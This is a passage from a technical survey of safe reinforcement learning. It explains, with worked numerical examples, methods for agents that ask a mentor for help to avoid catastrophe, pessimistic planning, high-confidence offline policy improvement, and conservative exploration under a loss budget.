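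The advisor must almost never approve a wrong plan. In the example, the probability that it submits a wrong code must be at most δ, which is about 10⁻⁸ at n = 40 and 10⁻²⁰ at n = 10,000. Confirming the 10⁻⁸ rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent reviews of wrong codes without an error. A human reviewer who approved 1% of wrong codes would have a 63% chance of causing a disaster over 100 such reviews.

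The condition applies in every dangerous state separately, so a low average error rate isn't enough. If one wrong code reliably fools the advisor, the condition fails, even if the advisor judges all the others correctly. The designers might not notice this problem from the average, since an advisor who types at random would almost never produce that string. But if the string is on the learner's list, the learner may well type it and ask.

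As in the earlier theorems, the advisor must also sometimes take each step the plan requires. The condition would fail if replacing the valve meant first shutting down the cooling system and no operator would ever do that.

Once the danger has passed, the advisor must be sane in the original sense. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic, since it requires only that the agent can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse, that preserves most of the value, and that leaves no pending disaster only the agent could prevent. The agent might set up other agents to maintain this arrangement and then destroy itself. The original agent's actions would then have no effect, so every policy in those states would be optimal and the condition would hold trivially.

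However, the model requires every safe state to have an action that is certain to keep the danger away. If a new valve might also corrode, installing it would leave the plant in a dangerous state, because the risk would return whatever anyone did. Mitigation would then mean installing a valve that can't corrode or a system that reliably replaces valves forever. If people can only keep suppressing a threat, such as a disease that returns every few years, mitigation never ends and the theorem gives no guarantee.

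## Asking a mentor without a list of possible environments

The delegation theorems all assume a list of hypotheses that each specify every transition probability, one of which must be true. Nobody could write such a list for a surgical robot, which never meets the same situation twice. Benjamin Plaut and co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, replace the list with the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. In an older approach by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, the agent still has Bayesian beliefs, but over an infinite set of possible worlds, and it plans for the worst of the likely ones.

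### Judging danger by similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. On each step, the agent sees a situation x, a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step after taking action a in situation x. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, on the same sequence of situations.

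If the payoff, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, is 0.9999 at each step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only 37%. The total regret therefore has to go to zero as the number of steps t grows, whereas in most learning theory it is enough for the average regret per step to go to zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

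Write M(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. The central assumption, called local generalization, is that for some constant L and all situations x and x′,

|μ(x, M(x)) − μ(x, M(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the risk increases by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent only has to measure how far its current situation is from earlier ones in which it asked the mentor, and doesn't have to know L.

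Whether the assumption holds depends on how the numbers describe the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the assumption may fail for a description that records only the width. A better description would give the two spots numbers that are far apart.

### When the agent asks: a small example

The 2024 paper includes a simple algorithm for situations that consist of a single number. Suppose that number, x, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close an obstacle is. The mentor drives on if x is at most 0.37 and brakes otherwise. The agent expects to run for 100 steps. It divides this range into intervals of length 0.1 and splits an interval in half after using it 10 times.

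1. At x = 0.32, the agent has no answer yet for the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, so it asks. The mentor drives on.
2. At x = 0.34, it is in the same interval and drives on without asking.
3. At x = 0.39, it drives on again, although the mentor would brake.
4. At x = 0.71, it is in a new interval, so it asks. The mentor brakes.
5. After ten steps in the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, the agent returns to it at x = 0.38 and splits it at 0.35. The right half contains no answer, so the agent asks and learns to brake there.

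The third step is a mild mistake. The mentor would still drive on at 0.37, which is 0.02 away, so with L = 1 the agent adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk. Under local generalization, the choice between two actions can't matter much near the point where the mentor switches from one to the other.

With so few steps, these mild mistakes can still add up to a large risk, so the guarantee needs longer runs and finer intervals. The agent starts with g intervals per unit of length and splits each one after t/g uses. Suppose the situations span a range of length w and the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K stretches with one action each. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent asks at most (w + 4)g questions and has regret of at most 2LKt/g².

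In the example, w and L are 1 and K is 2. With g = t^(3/4) and a million steps, the agent asks the mentor on at most 16% of the steps, and its chance of survival is at most 0.004 below the mentor's. With 100 million steps, these limits fall to 5% and 0.0004.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

The mentor's policy also has to be reasonably simple. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any agent whose questions become rare has worst-case regret approaching 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

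The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action adds at most 1/20,000 to the risk of a step, which satisfies local generalization. But an agent that asks only 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

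The theorems therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a family that the agent knows. When there are two actions, a family's complexity can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family includes every possible combination of actions. Policies of the form "brake above some point" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy brakes at 0.2 and drives on at 0.6.

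A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the main theorems instead require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that counts the mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor.

A simple family isn't enough without local generalization either. Suppose the mentor brakes in only one of the 10,000 sections, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. The family of such mentor policies also has VC dimension 1. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions has at most about a 10% chance of asking in the section where the mentor brakes, and a million random situations will almost certainly take it there. Plaut and colleagues prove the general result, so some assumption has to limit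 the harm from a single mistake.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets can also earn high reward, with both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that it can.

The environment is now an MDP, possibly with infinitely many states, and may contain traps. Local generalization applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent is in state s and copies the mentor's action from s′ instead of taking the mentor's action for s, the probability of any event on the next step changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over t steps minus the agent's, when each runs separately from the same starting state.

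One version of the algorithm handles two actions, and the agent can run copies of it to handle more. It begins with a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the known family and gives each one equal weight. On each step it does the following:

1. Predict the mentor's action by choosing at random according to the candidates' weights.
2. Search the stored answers for a state where the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none within a distance of t^(−1/(n+1)), ask, copy the mentor and store the answer.
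3. Otherwise, take the predicted action.
4. Whatever happened in steps 2 and 3, observe the mentor's answer with probability t^(−1/(2n+2)) and lower the weight of every candidate that disagrees with it.

The distance test limits the damage from each wrong prediction, and the random questions limit the number of wrong predictions. With one dimension and 100 million steps, the agent asks at random on 1% of the steps, or about a million times. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. The distance threshold is 0.0001, so with L = 1 each mistake changes what happens next with a probability of at most 0.0001. The chance that the agent's path ever differs from the mentor's is then about 1%.

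In the worst case, the agent earns nothing after it leaves that course. It could lose up to 100 million units of reward with a probability of 1%, so its regret is about a million units, or 1% of the maximum. In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

multiplied by factors for L, the complexity of the family, the concentration of the states and the size of the region that the agent visits.

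This argument doesn't need the discount sensitivity τ, because it treats every departure from the mentor's course as permanent. For the same reason, the bound is no better in an environment where the agent recovers quickly. The bound also implies a limit on the discounted shortfall. With γ = 0.9999999, almost all the weight falls within the first 100 million steps, so the discounted shortfall in the example is also about 0.01.

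### What the mentor and the designers must supply

The mentor can be suboptimal but has to follow one fixed policy that depends only on the current state. A worse mentor makes the guarantee weaker. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly always safe mentor exists for it.

The agent is designed only to predict what its mentor would do and never uses rewards, so it can't learn to outperform the mentor. The method is therefore useful when the mentor is a person with little time, rather than a program that can run as often as needed.

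In practice, the number of dimensions is the main obstacle. Ignoring the other factors, the agent asks on fewer than 1% of steps after 100 million steps in one dimension, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps in 10 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

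The set of candidate policies can also be enormous. According to a bound in the 2024 paper, a family with VC dimension d needs at most (41t)^d candidates at the required precision. For d = 5 and t = one million steps, the bound is about 10³⁸, and the simple version of the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate.

The designers also have to set t in advance. Plaut and colleagues state that standard doubling methods remove this requirement, but those methods restart the algorithm, and when errors are permanent, restarting seems to cause the same problem here as in Kosoy's algorithm.

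### Whether agents can recognize the unfamiliar

The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. Experiments suggest that learned agents can miss important differences between states. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used PPO, a common training method, to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, an agent can learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. They then let the agent ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when it should ask.

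Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules based on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. A distance measure built on that state would then treat a level with the coin in a new place as familiar. A late question loses only some reward in this game, but it would be useless in an environment with traps.

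*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for studying when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back, in a range of simulated environments. The agent has no contact with the expert during training and has to make these decisions at test time, under changed conditions. This is harder than the setting of the theorems, where the agent learns from every answer and can ask as often as it likes at the start.

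Sometimes no mentor is available, but the agent can safely do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that, on each input, either commits to acting or abstains, where a bad commitment can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Any algorithm that always commits on the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore and cannot achieve sublinear regret.

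Without a mentor, a cautious algorithm achieves sublinear expected regret when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But its regret bound still depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) needs no measure of similarity. It assumes only that the true environment belongs to a countable set of world-models, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The environment may depend on the whole history, and the agent may never be able to return to an earlier state. The agent has one set of beliefs about the world and another about the mentor's policy.

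The designers choose a level of pessimism β between 0 and 1. On each step, the agent does the following:

1. Collect the most likely world-models until their combined belief exceeds β.
2. Find the policy whose worst value across these models is highest. Call this value Y.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to current beliefs, and let X be the value of that mentor policy in that world.
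4. Draw a positive random number Z. Defer to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is 0. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

In the earlier machine example, action d always earns 0.5 and action c either earns 1 or breaks the machine. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that c is good. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only that hypothesis, so it takes c without asking and accepts a 10% risk of breaking the machine. With β = 0.95, it must consider both hypotheses. The worst value of c is then close to 0, so the pessimistic policy is to take d, and Y is 0.5.

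Suppose the agent also believes that the mentor takes c a quarter of the time. If it draws the world where c is good, X is 0.625, so it defers if Z is below 0.125. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers on about 5.6% of steps. It sees the mentor take c after about 71 steps on average. If the machine survives, the agent takes c on its own from then on.

Here the agent learns from the result of the mentor's action. Kosoy's learner would have inferred from the choice alone that c is safe, because its hypotheses link the advisor's behaviour to the environment. Cohen and Hutter don't need to assume such a link.

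They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, and neither gives a rate of convergence. Like asymptotic optimality, they cover only how well the agent does from its current situation onward.

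Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about unprecedented events. For any event that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in a particular false world. This world matches the true one until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. As long as the event has never happened, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the false one among its plausible models, so any plan that causes the event has a worst value of 0.

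The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But if w is one in a million, limiting the probability to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. With so many models to consider, the agent may need the mentor for a very long time before it can do anything useful alone.

The theorem also covers only events that the agent's own action completes. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the higher reward more than half the time. An outside observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% sure that they don't, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. If β is close to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%. A dangerous event could happen the same way, with the agent preparing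 it and an unsuspecting mentor taking the last step.

The published algorithm requires too much computation to be practical because it considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. At γ = 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. With two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are about 10²⁷⁶ sequences. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations.

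### How the guarantees compare with delegation

| | Kosoy's delegation | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | The optimal policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start | The mentor, from the agent's current situation |
| Traps | The learner takes only actions that a sane advisor might take, apart from a small risk of dropping the truth | The agent may make mistakes, but similarity keeps the probability of lasting harm small | The reward guarantee ignores traps already entered, and a separate theorem limits new kinds of events |
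| Discount factor | Regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, and the settings depend on γ | None, because the goal is total reward over t steps | Any fixed γ below 1, with guarantees as time goes on |
| Questions | Of the order of (horizon)^(1/4) | Of the order of t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | The probability of asking goes to 0, with no limit on the total |

At a horizon of 100 million steps, the earlier delegation example with two hypotheses allowed about 500 questions on average, while the one-dimensional example here needs about a million. Most of that gap reflects how much the designers know at the start. Kosoy's learner only has to find out which of a few complete descriptions is true, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent has to explore a continuous space one answer at a time.

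## Testing a new policy and holding it to a loss budget

Delegation and mentor methods need someone who can show the learner what is safe. Many organizations instead have years of records of a baseline policy and can absorb some lost income. Designers can use the records to test a candidate policy before anyone runs it, or they can let the learner try new policies immediately and track how far it may fall behind the baseline. Most results of both kinds concern problems in which no single error is fatal. Below, δ′ is the probability that a guarantee fails, and b is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose.

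### A confidence test on recorded data

The recorded runs reflect the baseline's choices, and a candidate policy would choose differently. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) corrects for this with importance sampling. It multiplies each run's return by the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate, divided by their probability under the baseline. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance.

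Suppose the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.9. Each use of the first action multiplies a run's weight by 1.8, and each use of the second multiplies it by 0.2. A 10-step run that uses only the first action has a weight of about 357, but the baseline produces such a run only once in 1,024 runs on average. A few runs can therefore dominate the average.

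To guard against this, Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted returns at some number c and compute a lower confidence bound. If x̄ is the average of n capped returns and s their standard deviation, the bound is

x̄ − s·√(2 ln(2/δ′)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ′)/(3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the average, so any error it introduces is an underestimate. With δ′ = 0.05, x̄ = 0.5, s = 0.5 and c = 2, the bound is 0.19 for 100 runs and 0.44 for 1,000 runs. If the baseline is worth 0.4, the candidate passes with 1,000 runs but not with 100.

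The designers must not test a candidate on the same data they used to choose it. If they tested two candidates on the same runs, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of an error could reach 10%. With 20 candidates it could reach 100%, so the test would guarantee nothing. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the runs to choose a single candidate and the other four fifths to test it. If the candidate fails, they keep the baseline.

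The procedure returns a policy worse than a chosen threshold with probability at most δ′. This limits the chance of approving a policy worse than the baseline only if the threshold is at least the baseline's true performance. In the experiments, the threshold was estimated from data, and an estimate 0.02 too low would allow the test to approve a policy 0.02 worse than the baseline. The test also doesn't limit how bad a wrongly approved policy can be. For a baseline worth 0.80 and δ′ = 0.05, the expected shortfall is still at most 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

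The designers can deploy the approved policy, collect new runs and test again. Each round adds a risk of wrong approval, so the chance of at least one over k rounds can grow to kδ′. (The paper has 2δ′, which seems to be a misprint.) At 5% per round, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a small grid, on advertising data from a Fortune 20 company and on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They set δ′ to 0.05. In Mountain Car, the bound above never approved a change with 50 runs, but it did with 900. It needed only 400 when the search used cross-validation to decide how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. A bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could approve improvements with as few as 50 runs, but its error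 rate is only approximately δ′. The rate of wrong approvals stayed below δ′ in all three tests, at zero on the grid and the advertising data and under 0.6% in Mountain Car.

All three tasks consist of short, separate runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites an earlier result that the amount of data importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the length of a run. In the example with two actions, the average squared weight is about 141 for runs of 10 steps and about 3 × 10²¹ for runs of 100 steps. The method can suit website visits, but it would be of little use for a plant that runs continuously.

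### Comparing both policies in the same plausible world

Designers can avoid these weights by using the records to build a model of the environment. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate the transition probabilities and then consider every model within a certain distance of the estimate. With S states, A actions and N observations of an action in a state, that distance is

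√((2/N)·ln(SA·2^S/δ′)).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. For 10 states, 3 actions and δ′ = 0.05, it is 0.52 after 100 observations and 0.16 after 1,000.

The standard way to use such a set is to accept a candidate only if its worst value over all the models is at least the baseline's best value. This test can reject a policy that is certainly better. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the candidate earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state. Both policies then reach a second state, where they act alike and receive either +10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The candidate's worst value is −9 and the baseline's best value is +10, so the candidate fails, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline in both models.

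Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each model and look for the policy π that maximizes

min over plausible models M of [value of π in M − value of the baseline in M].

This quantity is 0 for the baseline, so the best policy never scores below 0. If the true environment is in the set, which has probability at least 1 − δ′, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. It can also depart from the baseline in states where the model is accurate and follow it in states where the model may be inaccurate.

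Sometimes the best policy chooses at random. Suppose two models are plausible, and the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Neither guarantees an improvement, because each only equals the baseline in one of the models. A policy that flips a fair coin between them earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the baseline in both models.

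The drawback is the amount of computation. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every large case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for one given candidate is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm makes the problem tractable by assuming that the model is exactly right about the baseline's own actions. They justify this by arguing that the baseline usually generated the data, so its actions are the best documented. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes each action some of the time, the algorithm treats the whole model as exact and loses all its caution. They also note that the algorithm has no formal proof.

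In a simulation of trading energy with a battery, Petrik and colleagues assumed that the physics of the battery was known and only the price movements were uncertain, so the learner had to estimate transitions among 10 price states instead of 1,000 combinations of state and action. The approximate algorithm gave the best results in most cases, though the averages cover only five runs. On a grid problem, averaged over 40 runs, it reliably improved on the baseline even with few samples. A policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline.

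### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. The designers choose a threshold N. If the data contain fewer than N examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action with at least N examples looks best.

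| Action | Baseline's probability | Examples in the data | Estimated value | New probability, with N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Action 3 looks best, but that estimate is based on only three examples. An ordinary learner would take action 3 every time. SPIBB leaves action 3's probability at 0.2 and moves action 1's probability to action 2.

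The rule copies the baseline's probabilities, not just its list of actions, so it also handles the earlier example of the two doors. A learner with too few records of either door would keep flipping the coin, which preserves the baseline's average of 0.5.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

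ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ))·√((2/N)·ln(2SA·2^S/δ′)) − (estimated gain over the baseline).

V_max is the largest possible return. Designers can choose the threshold N freely, whereas a theorem about the plain estimated model would need enough examples of every action in every state. But the guarantee is weak at realistic thresholds. In a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, a single reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, limiting ζ to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million if the estimated gain is small. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe at those settings is empirical.

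Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on the grid, where the baseline's performance was 0.4 and the optimum 0.6. They generated a new data set and trained new policies 100,000 times, then averaged performance over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but did very badly in the worst runs, sometimes even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, except that they fell slightly below it when both the threshold and the data set were very small.

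SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline is. In random environments with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to beat, and SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network on a simulated helicopter task. The policy trained without SPIBB was worse than the baseline on average. Adding SPIBB improved the average at thresholds of 1 and above, and improved the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

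Later variants relax the requirements. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove guarantees for cases where people collected the data without recording their policy, so the learner has to estimate the baseline. They report that performance is only slightly worse than when the baseline is known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) permits slight changes to the probabilities of actions with little data.

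A low threshold offers little protection against rare disasters. If an action has a 1% chance of permanent loss, there is an 82% chance that 20 examples of it include no disaster. The new policy might then take this action on every visit, although the baseline took it only occasionally.

### A running account of lost reward

A test on records can only approve what the records cover. To learn about anything else, the agent has to try it, and a company may be willing to pay for that as long as its income never falls too far. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this problem for bandits, where no choice affects what the learner can do later. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and μ(aₛ) the average reward of the action taken at step s, they require

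μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − b)·μ₀·t at every step t.

The left side minus the right side is the learner's reserve, which must never go below zero. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step and b = 0.1, so the learner has to average at least 0.45. Each baseline step adds 0.05 to the reserve, so 100 of them add 5. An untried action might earn nothing, in which case each step with it would use up 0.45 and the reserve would cover 11 such steps. After those 111 steps, the learner would have earned 50 against a required 49.95, and another step with no reward would take the reserve below zero.

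The reserve shrinks more slowly if the learner can prove a higher minimum reward for the new action. If that proven minimum were 0.4 per step, the same reserve would last 100 steps, and at 0.45 the learner could use the action indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues build this into an algorithm called Conservative UCB. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard method that always takes the action with the highest plausible reward. On each step, Conservative UCB does the following:

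1. Compute a confidence interval for the average reward of every action.
2. Find the action with the highest upper limit.
3. Work out what the reserve would be after taking it, valuing every non-baseline action, past and present, at its lower limit.
4. If the result is zero or more, take the action. Otherwise take the baseline's.

Evidence about a new action thus restores part of the reserve, because the learner revalues its earlier tries whenever the lower limit rises. But the recovery can be slow when rewards are noisy. Suppose a new action has a true mean reward of 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, there are four alternatives to the baseline and δ′ = 0.05. If the observed average stays at 0.6, the simplest intervals in the paper require about 2,500 tries before the lower limit reaches 0.45. During those tries, the learner needs a reserve of up to 78 units, equivalent to almost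 1,600 baseline steps. The action is better than the baseline, so trying it loses no reward, but the learner can't yet prove this.

Alternating between the baseline and new actions leads to much less regret than running the baseline first and exploring afterwards. A learner that runs the baseline until its loss budget can cover a whole run of ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of order √(Kn)/(bμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives and n the number of steps. Conservative UCB, which alternates, has regret of order √(Kn) + K/(bμ₀). With K = 4, n = one million and bμ₀ = 0.05, these are 40,000 and 2,080 units, leaving out constants and logarithms.

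Wu and colleagues also prove that the additional regret is unavoidable. For any algorithm that obeys the rule, there are environments in which its regret is at least of order K/(bμ₀), even if the rule applies only at the end of the run.

In simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three others had 0.4. With b = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. A version that had to estimate the baseline's reward did only slightly worse than one that knew it. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) later showed that simple changes to how the reserve is calculated and how actions are chosen can improve performance significantly.

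The loss budget is tracked using average rewards, so an unlucky streak can still leave a company short of cash. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the rule to the rewards the learner actually receives, which is possible because its baseline gives a known, constant reward. If no reward is negative, the learner can calculate its reserve from the rewards it has received and take a risk only when the reserve would keep it within budget even if the next reward were zero.

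### What a change of policy costs

In an MDP, a few steps with a new policy may leave the agent in a poor state, and the baseline then earns less than usual until the agent recovers. Garcelon and colleagues therefore need a different way to calculate the reserve.

They use the bias span, which limits how much a policy's starting state can add to or subtract from its total reward. If a policy has a long-run average reward of g per step and a bias span of H, its expected reward over n steps lies between ng − H and ng + H, wherever it starts. To be safe, the learner assumes that the baseline would have had the best possible start and that each of its own episodes had the worst. Write g₀ and H₀ for the baseline's average reward and bias span. If episode j lasts nⱼ steps and its policy has an average reward of at least gⱼ and a bias span of Hⱼ, both calculated from a pessimistic model, then the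 reserve is at least

Σⱼ [nⱼ·(gⱼ − (1 − b)·g₀) − Hⱼ] − H₀.

The printed condition is missing the factor 1 − b in the sum over past episodes. This must be a mistake, because without that factor the baseline's own steps would add nothing to the reserve.

For example, let the baseline earn 0.5 per step with a bias span of 1, and let b = 0.1. The learner wants to run a new policy for 20 steps. This policy has a bias span of 3, and the learner can be sure of an average of only 0.35 per step from it. In a bandit, this would use up 20 × 0.1 = 2 units of the budget, which take 40 baseline steps to build up. Here the learner must also cover the new policy's span of 3, a span of 1 for the episode in which it ran the baseline, and another 1 for the baseline it is competing with. The total is 7 units, which take 140 baseline steps.

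The bias span counts against the learner once per episode, however long the episode lasts, so longer episodes reduce the loss per step. The switching term of about 2τ/T in Kosoy's setting shrinks as blocks get longer for the same reason, and τ is within a factor of two of the bias span. But the learner has to check the reserve before an episode starts, when it doesn't know how long the episode will last. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use Ouyang and colleagues' limit on episode length, so the learner can work out in advance the most it could lose.

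Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds this check to UCRL2. If the reserve is too small for the optimistic plan, the learner runs the baseline for that episode. With high probability, the rule holds at every step, and the regret after t steps still grows like √t. However, the learner may have to run the baseline for on the order of √t steps, while in a bandit that number grows only logarithmically. If the environment resets after every episode, the number of baseline episodes also grows logarithmically.

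Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items. The best policy earns 0.603 per step on average, and the baseline earns 0.565 with a bias span of 0.651. At b = 0.1, running the baseline for about 12 steps would build up enough loss budget to cover its span once. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the rule at any of the tested values of b, whereas UCRL2 often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. CUCRL2 learned more slowly at the start, and the delay was longer when b was smaller. In the experiments, CUCRL2 re-evaluated earlier policies with the latest data, which improves the estimates, but the proof does not cover this change.

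Assuming that the environment is ergodic rules out traps and also any action that lets the agent stay where it is indefinitely, such as waiting beside the button in the earlier example. The proof needs this assumption because the learner must find a lower bound on the reward of every policy it has used, and that bound depends on how long the slowest policy might take to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

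### Lower bounds and stricter rules

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large a reserve the learner must build up by running the baseline, and show that this amount is both necessary and sufficient. They use it to improve the lower bound on regret for bandits and to prove new ones for MDPs with finitely many states and for other settings. So no algorithm can avoid all of the extra regret that comes from protecting the baseline.

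A reserve also lets the learner perform badly for a long stretch, which users may not accept. After 10,000 baseline steps in the example with μ₀ = 0.5, the learner has saved 500 units and could earn nothing for the next 1,111 steps without exceeding its loss budget. A company might survive this, but a patient who arrived during those steps would not benefit from the earlier savings.

The per-episode rule in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* prevents this. Saving up then has no benefit, so the learner needs another way to explore, such as mixing policies at random. If a baseline episode is worth 10 and the learner may lose 0.5, it can run an unknown policy with probability 5% and the baseline otherwise. Even if the unknown policy earns nothing, the expected reward is 9.5. The learner can do this from the first episode, but it can't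 raise the probability above 5% until it knows more about the new policy.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the action in every round to have an expected reward of at least 1 − b times the baseline's. The learner knows the baseline's action and reward. In an ordinary bandit, this rule would prevent the learner from trying any action whose expected reward might be zero. But in a linear bandit, an action is a list of numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so similar actions have similar expected rewards. If the vector of weights has length at most 1, an action within a distance of 0.05 of the baseline's has an expected reward at most 0.05 lower. With μ₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the rule allows a loss of 0.05 per round, so the learner can safely try any such action from the start and use the results to learn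 in which directions it can safely go further.

Trying nearby actions matters because the baseline's records may not show how reward changes in other directions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that even a precise estimate of the baseline's reward may leave most of the unknown weights undetermined.

### How a loss budget compares with the switching bound

| | Test on records | Running account | Switching bound |
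|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | The chance of adopting a worse policy, or the size of the loss after adopting it | The loss in total expected reward at every step | The loss in discounted reward from the start |
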